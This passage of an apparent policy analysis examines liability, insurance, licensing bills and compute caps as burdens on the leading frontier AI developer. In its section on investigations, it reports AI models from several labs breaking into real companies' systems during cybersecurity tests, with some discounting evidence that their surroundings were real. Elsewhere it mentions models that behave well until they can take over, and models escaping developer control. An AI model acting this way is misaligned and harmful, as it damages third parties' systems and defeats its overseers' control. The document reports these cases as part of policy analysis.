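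Because this rule uses a compute threshold, it is absolute and covers several developers at once. Two provisions could still fall more heavily on the leader. First, if one model derives from another, including by fine-tuning or distillation (training a new model to imitate the old one), every frontier developer in the chain may have to pay the victims in full and then recover a share from the others. A leader could therefore have to pay for harm done by a copy of its model, unless its own contribution was too remote. Second, a developer that releases its model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of the model.

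A developer would also pay if a model it had kept internal got out and caused a catastrophe, whereas Tan's escrow applies only to deployment.

OpenAI, by contrast, has backed a bill that would limit developers' liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes the Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would protect developers from lawsuits over disasters of roughly the same size. To qualify, a company would have to publish safety and transparency reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

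### Companies that cannot pay

The main weakness of the Future of Life Institute's bill is that it doesn't require insurance, money in escrow or a minimum amount of assets. A company is *judgment-proof* if it can't pay all the damages it might owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000, and so takes too little care and too many risks.

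Losses from AI could be far larger. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares them with the losses from Hurricane Katrina, estimated at $125 billion, and from the coronavirus pandemic, which may have cost the United States $16 trillion.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose among several levels of safety. The table adds up the costs of each level in millions of dollars. The third column counts the whole expected harm, while the last counts only what the developer could lose under strict liability.

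| Safety measures and their cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None:** 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| **Basic:** 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| **Advanced:** 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| **Comprehensive:** 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The developer chooses the basic measures even though the comprehensive ones would be best for society. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule partly because a careful developer is not liable at all, which gives even a company facing bankruptcy a reason to take more care. Shavell had already shown this in general terms.

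Ramakrishnan's numbers only partly support this. If a court accepts the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer spends 50 on them and owes nothing, which is better than an expected cost of 60. If the court insists on the comprehensive measures, which cost 200, the developer keeps the basic ones and risks bankruptcy. It would choose the comprehensive measures only if it had more than about $30 billion to lose, or more than $37.5 billion under strict liability.

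Unequal wealth can also change who leads. Suppose that in Tan's example the law sets a liability of 200, which developer A can pay in full, while B can pay only 50. A will wait to deploy until *V* reaches 62.5, but B will deploy at 25. A liability that falls on whoever deploys first therefore holds back the richer developer more, so the poorer one can deploy before it.

### Insurance and near misses

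Insurance could make up for missing assets, but companies in this position have little reason to buy it. If Shavell's person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that other people would otherwise bear. A government would therefore have to make insurance compulsory. In Shavell's model, a fully insured company takes the right amount of care if its premium depends on how much care it takes, and none if the insurer can't observe its care.

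AI insurers are badly placed to assess the risks they cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they lack data on how often losses occur and how large they are. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers were doing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges in its summary that a single failure could cause losses larger than any insurer can absorb. Compulsory insurance could still cover harms in the billions, and U.S. law has imposed a similar requirement on nuclear operators since 1957.

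The law professor Gabriel Weil would require developers to carry more liability insurance the more dangerous their models' capabilities are, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. This rule would target the leader if the leader has the most dangerous model, since that developer would have to buy the most insurance. But such rules can also protect a rich leader from competition. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that they may shut out companies with few assets even when those companies' work is worth its risks.

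Money in escrow can't disappear in a bankruptcy, but escrow is expensive even for a developer that never causes harm. If capital costs 10% a year, a developer with 200 in escrow loses 20 each year the custodian holds it.

Weil proposes charging developers for near misses to address harms that no insurance could cover. According to a commentary by LawAI, when a model does limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe, courts or legislatures could add *punitive damages*, a payment on top of compensation for the victims. Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $100 million. If it also has a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss, punitive damages of $10 billion for the near miss would make the developer bear the full expected cost.

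This would probably affect the leader most, since it is the first to reach capabilities whose failures could become catastrophes. But the calculation requires two probabilities that nobody knows well, and a jury would have to judge how close an accident came to being much worse. LawAI also accepts that the method fails for dangers that give no warning. A model that behaved well until it could take over would never produce the near miss that the method depends on.

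### The case against special rules for AI

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. If they must pay for every harm, they may withhold models that would be worth having. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a crypto wallet. Few people would want the developer to be liable just because its model taught well. A model that helps some criminals attack computer systems may also help many more people defend them.

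Tan's model leaves out such benefits, but they are easy to add. If a working AGI were worth an extra 30 to the public, the planner would deploy once the developers' own value reached 32.5, and the right liability would fall from 200 to 80. A leader's work may be especially likely to benefit others because rivals learn from it, so a rule that counts only the leader's harms could delay deployment too long.

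Weil replies that a developer is liable for negligence only if it was careless, and that there may be no precaution against behaviour that nobody can yet predict. Ramakrishnan answers that a court can find it negligent to release a model that unpredictable at all. His argument is stronger as legal doctrine, though it is uncertain how often juries would find a developer negligent for releasing a popular product.

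Ramakrishnan would help victims who can't see inside a lab by letting a jury infer negligence from a model's behaviour when it is plainly unacceptable, such as urging a user to commit suicide. This would remove much of the difficulty that the Future of Life Institute gives as a reason for strict liability. He also warns that both negligence and strict liability can discourage developers from investigating risks, and he wants regulation that applies before harm occurs too.

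Other critics would limit liability further. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies under government oversight, in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Kevin Frazier argues that differing state rules would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers, and that it is too early to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI are still forming. In *The case for AI liability*, a reply to Frazier, Weil (2025) objects that blocking state rules would leave a vacuum. Frazier's concern about small developers is a weak objection to the Future of Life Institute's bill, which applies only to companies that train very large models, but a stronger one to compulsory insurance for everyone.

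### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman would deal with judgment-proof developers by making their competitors pay. If a frontier company caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the other frontier companies would cover the rest of the damages. Each would pay according to its riskiness, estimated from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. American insurers already have a similar arrangement, in which the surviving companies help pay the customers of one that fails.

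This *shared residual liability* gives each company a reason to care about the others' safety. Friedman expects companies to monitor one another, share tools for keeping models under control and agree on common standards, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. Leader-only liability provides none of these incentives, because the leader saves no money by helping a careless follower and may gain if the follower has an expensive accident.

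But shared liability makes second place more expensive. In Tan's example, suppose a misaligned AGI would make the leader owe 50 in damages, but the leader can pay only 30. If nobody covers the remaining 20, the race threshold is 20. If the follower has to cover it, the threshold falls to 15, because the follower can no longer avoid liability by staying behind. The victims receive more money, but each player has a stronger reason to deploy before the other.

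The arrangement could still be worthwhile if the cooperation it encourages makes AGI safer. Raising π from 0.8 to 0.9 would cut the two players' combined expected loss from 40 to 20. The value of Friedman's proposal therefore depends on whether companies would respond to shared liability by helping each other or by hurrying.

Companies might also become careless if others were going to pay. Friedman would limit this by making rivals pay only after the company at fault had run out of money, with exceptions if its collapse would interrupt important safety work or pass its technology to someone less careful. Another option is to treat the rivals' payments as loans that the company must repay. He sees some use in the remaining temptation to be careless, since companies that fear a reckless competitor have more reason to watch it. To do so, they would need to see its unreleased models and safety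 tests, which are among the things a company in a race least wants its rivals to see.

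## Licensing and official scrutiny of the most capable developers

A government inspector can examine a company's unreleased models without handing them to a competitor. If the company also needs a licence, the government can block a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, which no lawsuit can do. Inspection and licensing take time, and they usually delay the leader more than its followers.

### What a three-month review costs

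The leader is usually the first to bring a new kind of capability to the reviewer, who then has to work out which tests to run and what result would be good enough. Followers who apply later benefit from that work. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The leader's model is the most likely to raise both problems before methods for measuring them exist. Makers of new kinds of medical devices face a similar disadvantage.

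Suppose the leader has a model ready today, a follower will have an equally good one in either 4 or 12 months, and a review takes three months. The table shows how many months the leader then has the market to itself.

| | 4-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| **No review** | 4 | 12 |
| **Only the leader needs a review** | 1 | 9 |
| **Both need a three-month review** | 4 | 12 |
| **The follower's review takes only one month** | 2 | 10 |

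If the follower is exempt, the leader loses three-quarters of a short lead but only a quarter of a long one. If both face the same wait, both earn their money later and the leader keeps its lead. In the last row, the leader loses two months because of precedent alone. Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that the 4-month column is more realistic. With a 4-month lead, a five-month review would let an exempt follower reach the market first.

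How far a three-month review sets the leader back depends largely on what the company may do while it waits. If the licence covers only the release, the company can use the waiting model to build the next one, so it loses sales but keeps its technical lead. Its reviews can also overlap, in which case it loses the three months only once. If it had to get each model approved before training the next, an exempt follower would gain three months per generation and would close a four-month lead during the second review.

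The table also assumes that the follower makes the same progress whatever the leader does. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are about 4 to 8 months behind American ones, but would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped entirely, because much of their progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. If they closed the gap at a steady rate, a three-month stop would shorten the lead by a quarter, or one to two months, instead of three. Followers that do more of their own research would gain more from the same stop.

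One way to protect the leader is to give the reviewer a deadline. OpenAI proposed this in a June 2026 blueprint that would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the U.S. government's AI testing body, for evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. It would also be weakest for the leader, since reviewers are most likely to run out of time on a model unlike any they have seen.

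### Four federal proposals

In June the White House issued an executive order that, by Khan's account, focuses on voluntary clearance before release. Members of Congress want firmer rules, and by early December 2026 they had three serious bills to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models. Anthropic has been circulating a fourth text, and none of the four is law.

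| | What triggers a review | Who can block a model | Do followers face the same gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Being a large developer of advanced models | The federal government | Partly: duties vary with the developer's size |
| **MONITOR Act** | Releasing an advanced model | The federal government, by withholding approval | Yes, if their models count as advanced |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Using or releasing a frontier model | The Commerce Secretary | Yes, if their models count as frontier models |
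| **Anthropic's draft** | Passing fixed lines, then every 180 days | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Yes, once they pass the same lines |

No row mentions the leader, so any extra burden on it would come from arriving first, having the least precedent, or facing stricter treatment from officials.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the bills and the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, with Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, and Franklin said it was aimed at only a "handful of companies". The July version would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. In November, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) covered Trahan's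 revision in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. The revision would let states go further and add RSI as a category of catastrophic risk, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only full licensing system of the four, so it comes closest to the example above. A developer would have to wait for approval before each release of an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking, as under the FRONTIER Act.

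The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, internal or external. This would burden a company with a strong unreleased model more than a wait before release, because the company couldn't use the model for its own research until the evaluators had finished. It would lose some of its technical lead as well as sales. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a smaller delay of this kind, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for its own research.

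CAISI could also require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources used in development. If the bound is the same for every company, it might favor the leader. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some scale, a follower's scores 90, and neither may gain more than 5 points in six months. The follower can't catch up as long as the leader uses its full allowance. To burden the leader more than the others, CAISI would have to give it a tighter bound.

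Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are sponsoring the bill. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which also promises civil penalties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If training compute quadruples every year, it grows eightfold in 18 months. A developer with an eighth of the leader's compute would by then have as much as the leader has today, and another developer might well be leading.

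States may act sooner. A report commissioned by California's governor and published on November 18 recommended giving the state authority to cap RSI and order emergency shutdowns. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a leader based in California could have to satisfy two authorities and wait for the slower one.

### Anthropic's draft

Politico made the fourth text public on October 16. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, treats the bill's authorship as unconfirmed and notes that its 37 pages never mention Anthropic by name. But TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework".

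The draft would allow the government to block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure about 50 people or do at least $1 billion of damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. An outside evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it. The initial suspension could last 45 days, which is three-eighths of a 4-month lead or an eighth of a 12-month lead.

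In practice, the leader would probably face little risk of suspension. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how much a suspension would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that nothing in the draft directs the court to consider the harm of not suspending the model. This test favours the leader, because the company with the most customers and the most valuable lead could show the largest loss.

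Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects auditors to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic's head of federal affairs responded to the criticism by saying that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

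The draft is stricter than California's law in whom it covers. Its compute threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and it also has a $500 million revenue test. Like the European presumption, the lower threshold would cover more followers from the start, including some that are far from the frontier. Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the top tier, and the description fits any rule with a fixed threshold. Such requirements are a minor burden for a large company but may determine whether a new one enters. The revenue test would reduce this burden for start-ups that have sold little.

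Hashim reads the draft as self-protection by a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. He quotes Zvi's view that Anthropic worries more about rules being enforced against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. That reading is harsh but plausible, and it doesn't make the fear unreasonable. In June Anthropic had proposed a regime in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed testing. Requiring the government to convince a judge would prevent an administration from using that power to settle a grudge, but it would also prevent a competent regulator from acting quickly on a model that nobody yet knows how to test.

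### Capping risk or rationing compute

The AI Futures Project proposes a cap on the risk each company may pose. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as the company's employees. Each assessor would estimate the company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period. A weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights for every company, would have to stay below a limit such as 1% a month.

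The group derives this figure from a hypothetical case in which assessors believe that going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that comes to very roughly 1% per company per month. (Three independent risks of 1% a month produce a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months.) The group admits that this limit is enormously high. By comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration allows a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

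Such a cap would normally bind the most capable company hardest, because more capable models can do more damage if they go wrong. Suppose assessors put the leader's risk at 3% a month and its two followers' at 1.2% and 0.4%. The leader has to cut its risk by two-thirds and the second company by a sixth, while the third has room to take more risk. The followers approach the same limit as they advance, so this is a role-based burden. A company can also escape it by becoming safer. If the leader cuts the same model's risk to 0.9%, it can stay in front, while a careless follower with a weaker model could have to stop.

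The compute rules, by contrast, slow both the leader and its followers without changing who is ahead, apart from two side effects. Developers must use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. A leader with 1,000 units of compute would keep 50 for this purpose and a follower with 250 would keep 12.5, so the leader would still have four times as much. Followers can narrow the gap by learning from the leader's published research, but the gap may widen if a follower with few customers struggles to find buyers for 70% of its capacity.

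Another of the group's options would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would apply to every company, but it would burden the leader more than its followers. After nine months, the leader would usually have released the model, and its rivals might be able to buy access to it. The leader would therefore lose the benefit of doing research with a model that nobody else has, while followers have no such model to give up.

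The group expects compute shares to be the cruder tool because they provide most of their extra time early, while models are still relatively weak, when the time would be worth more later. But they are harder to use against one firm, because an auditor can check how many processors served customers last month, whereas nobody could prove that an assessor's risk estimate was biased.

A small bias in one assessor's estimate could force a company to slow down. Suppose three assessors with equal weights put a company's monthly risk at 0.6%, 0.8% and 1%, for an average of 0.8%. If an official who dislikes the company gets the third assessor to say 1.8%, the average rises to almost 1.1% and the company has to slow down. Using the same weights for every company would not help, because the bias is in the estimate. The danger is greatest for a company close to the limit, as the leader usually will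 be.

### The White House accord

President Trump's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (September 29, 2026) relies on cooperation instead. TechSpot calls it a "morally binding" agreement that depends largely on companies policing themselves. It has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. A company that keeps to it therefore has no assurance that its rivals will do the same, which is the problem that produced the race.

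In October the White House presented its Super Intelligence Force, a group led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). At its first meeting the Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also put Emil Michael in charge of setting up ways to report incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It later told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

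Auditing every frontier developer burdens the leader no more than the others, except that the leader has more to disclose and probably more to lose from a leak. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations welcomed voluntary transparency but asked for mandatory, independent audits. They wrote that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models".

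### Whom the investigators chose

Those incidents had begun to come out in the summer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta confirmed a similar break-in, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). So did Google, whose model entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

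At least four developers, then, had the same kind of accident, but the best-known official inquiries concern two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces U.S. consumer protection law, had demanded documents from both companies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

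Anthropic has said that the American inquiry might bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. In Europe, the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover the tests because it exempts research.

Investigators may have chosen Anthropic and OpenAI because they hold the top two places in the ranking, because of the incidents, or because the companies disclosed them. The incidents alone explain the choice poorly, since Meta and Google had them too, and the number of victims doesn't clearly distinguish the two pairs of companies. Rank and disclosure both fit, but the two highest-ranked companies also made the disclosures that drew the most attention, so this sample of four can't show which factor mattered.

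Even the contrast with Meta and Google may be weaker than it looks. The FTC said that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony, but the public did not learn who they were. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face also came to light first, and an agency already investigating one company can easily add the next one that reports something similar. Rank may also matter indirectly, because a company with more capable agents is more likely to have one that can break into a real system by mistake. An investigator who looked only at incidents would therefore still investigate the leaders more often.

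Comparing how investigators treat a low-ranked company that reports a serious incident unprompted with how they treat a top-ranked company whose incident somebody else discovers would settle the matter. If they investigated only the first, other developers would learn that being candid is what gets them investigated. Compulsory reporting, which California already requires, weakens that lesson because a company that has to report anyway has less to lose by reporting.

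An investigation is an identity-based burden. If Google took the lead in January, Anthropic would still have to answer the FTC's questions about last summer, and Google would not. But if every developer needs a licence at the same level of capability, a follower that overtakes the leader will face the same reviewer.

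## The argument that a burden on leading slows every developer

People who expect a burden on leading to slow the whole field, followers included, rely on four premises:

1. Every contender expects to bear the burden if it takes the lead.
2. The burden reduces the value of leading by more than it reduces the value of following.
3. Developers adjust their speed to the difference between those two values.
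4. The burden is credible, and it is large compared with the prize.

The argument works only if all of its assumptions hold. A charge that costs followers as much as the leader, for example, doesn't reduce the reward for leading. Developers may also be racing for something the charge doesn't affect, or may not believe that anyone will ever collect the charge.

### How a prize sets the pace

Economists have studied the link between reward and speed since the 1970s, mostly in models of patent races. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, imagines several identical firms trying to make the same invention, with the whole prize going to whoever makes it first. Each firm spends a sum *x* at the start, which gives it a rate of discovery *h*(*x*), roughly its chance of succeeding in any given year. If the prize is worth *W*, the interest rate is *r* and the rivals' combined rate of discovery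 is *a*, the firm's expected profit is:

*W* *h*(*x*) / (*a* + *r* + *h*(*x*)) − *x*

Suppose two firms are competing, each must quadruple its spending to double its rate of discovery, and interest is negligible. Each firm then spends an eighth of the prize. If a government took half the prize from the winner, both firms would halve their spending and the invention would take about 41% longer on average, so speed would fall by a smaller proportion than the prize.

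In Loury's model, firms spend too much even when the prize equals the invention's value to society, because each firm considers how spending improves its own chances of winning but ignores how it reduces its rivals' chances. Adding firms makes the invention arrive sooner, although each firm spends less. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition can make research too fast for society's good. An AI race is dangerous as well as wasteful, so the case for shrinking the prize is stronger than it was for patents.

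### When the follower gives up

No firm can pull ahead in Loury's model, because each firm decides once and then waits. A burden on the leader applies before anyone has won, so its effect also depends on how firms behave when one is ahead.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms that must each complete a fixed number of steps. In each period, a firm can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than double the cost of one, and it sees its rival's choice only afterwards. When the firms are level near the finish, both take two steps at a time. A firm one step behind sometimes gives up and sometimes takes two steps, which lets it catch a leader that takes only one. A firm two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader finishes one step at a time.

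Suppose the prize is 20, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 3. Firms that are tied are then certain to take double steps once six steps remain. If a levy cuts the prize to 14, they are certain to do so only once four remain. But the levy has no effect when one firm is two steps ahead, because with or without it the follower drops out and the leader takes single steps.

Other models add luck to the race. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached the same conclusions for a race with two stages. If, as Amodei believes, American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, they are in the kind of race that a smaller prize can slow.

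Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, showed that the lead needed to make a rival give up depends on how much each firm values the prize, how impatient it is and how efficient its research is. A burden on one named firm makes winning less valuable to that firm alone, so a rival that was about to give up may decide to stay in the race.

The experimental evidence for these patterns is poor. Zizzo (2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model on human subjects in *Racing with uncertainty*. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were moderately behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Competitors who were level did invest more near the end, but investment tended to rise with progress anyway. Forecasts of how a burden would affect a leader with a particular lead therefore deserve less trust than the simpler claim that firms do more research for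 a bigger prize.

### Small leads and large ones

A government that wants a slower race must also decide whether to burden every lead or only the large ones. Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012) studied almost the same question in *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*, though their goal was more innovation.

In the simplest version of the model, two firms compete and can be at most two steps apart. The leader earns more the further ahead it is. Its patent protection can end at any moment, and when it does, the follower copies the leader's technology and draws level. The government decides how soon protection is likely to end, and it can set this differently for small and large leads. The table shows how much each firm's rate of research changes when the government raises the rate at which protection ends by one unit, as long as the firms keep doing some research.

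| Protection ends sooner for | Leader, one step ahead | Each firm, when level | Follower, one step behind | Follower, two steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Every lead** | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| **One-step leads only** | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Two-step leads only** | −2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Weakening protection for every lead slows every developer, but if only small leads lose protection, the leader speeds up to reach a larger lead that is still protected. Acemoglu and Akcigit call the underlying mechanism the "trickle-down" of incentives, in which a reward for being far ahead also motivates firms that are only slightly ahead, because they hope to get there.

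In the full model, protecting large leads more strongly than small ones raises economic growth from 1.86% to 2.04% a year. Weakening protection equally for leads of every size lowers growth. The abstract of an earlier version, Acemoglu and Akcigit (2006), *State-Dependent Intellectual Property Rights Policy*, also describes the growth-maximising policy as one that protects large leads more strongly.

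Someone who wants a slower race should therefore put the heaviest burden on the largest leads. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead fits this principle. A review of fixed length fits it less well, because it takes up a larger share of a small lead and so can encourage a developer to build a lead large enough to still be ahead when the review ends.

In this model, the burden is losing the lead, which is more like an order to share technology than a fine. In the simple version, a fine on firms two steps ahead would slow only the follower two steps behind, but this result depends on the assumption that each extra unit of research costs the same. In the full model, each extra unit costs more than the last, so making a large lead less profitable also discourages firms with smaller leads.

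The U.S. antitrust case against Microsoft may be a real example of the same mechanism. After the Department of Justice began the case in May 1998, the research spending of Microsoft and ten other large firms seems to have fallen relative to the average for the information technology sector. Restrictions on Microsoft should have helped the other ten, but they may have concluded that becoming the next Microsoft was worth less than before. Smaller firms may also have started to spend more, which would lower the relative figures even if the large firms' spending didn't change. Acemoglu and Akcigit don't claim to know which happened.

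### Three developers and a shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race that, unlike a patent race, carries a risk of catastrophe, and every developer's speed endangers all of them. The model covers the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each of *N* developers chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Faster progress is more dangerous mainly because safety knowledge takes time to build up. At the usual rate, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out every developer's stake.

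If there is no catastrophe, each developer has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize Π. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. The parameter κ measures how strongly timing affects those odds. Gan sets it at 7.5% a month, so a developer with a year's head start has about 2.5 times its rival's odds.

Gan then asks when a developer would accept another month of delay. The *value of a month* is the amount by which it would reduce the hazard, meaning the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, if every developer took the extra month. A developer that waits alone brings about only 1/*N* of that reduction. It also loses *r* from receiving its money a month later, and κ(*N* − 1)/*N* × Π/(Π + *NB*) from its worse chance of winning. Setting the benefit equal to the loss and multiplying by *N* gives the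 *racing hurdle*, the lowest value of a month at which the developer will wait:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*)

Gan uses three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth three times *B*. The hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.25% a month. If all three had to follow a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the prize would not affect the hurdle, because one of them would win it at any speed. They would also count the full hazard, so their hurdle would be only 0.25% a month.

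| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three developers race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Race with a contest half as decisive** | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| **Common rule, at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **Race with no reward for arriving early** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

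A research share of 0.06% is less absurd than it looks because compute doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months, 0.06% of a developer's compute is more than all the compute it had at the start. This growth also means that modest restraint causes little delay. Cutting research from 50% to 25% of compute delays arrival by only four months.

The contest for the prize seems to matter most, though its share of the reduction in risk depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of what the common rule achieves. If each developer first has to count the whole hazard that its own research creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average over the two orders is 65%. The contest and the uncounted hazard reinforce each other,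 and a burden on leading acts on only one of them.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan assumed that racing developers put half their compute into research, then chose the value of κ that made his equations produce that share. He did not measure how decisive the contest is, so its importance in his model is partly an assumption. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and he presents them as illustrations.

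If the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a hurdle of only 1.7% a month explains the same speed. A common rule would then reduce the risk to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the difference would fall to 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard that each developer ignores are alone enough to make it put at least half its compute into research. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, so they should be lower than his figure. But a developer that put the risk of a full-speed race at 5% to 10% would hurry even with no prize, and a burden on winning would not slow it below that pace.

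The length of the takeoff also matters. No value of κ produces the assumed research share if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months. If κ stays at 7.5% and the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months at normal racing speed, developers put everything except their safety share into capability research.

Gan's developers also choose one research share for the whole period and never react to who is ahead. His model can therefore show the effect of a burden placed on the eventual winner, but not of one that shifts between developers as the lead changes. The patent models in which competitors can see who is ahead cover that situation, but they leave out the danger.

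### A levy on the winner

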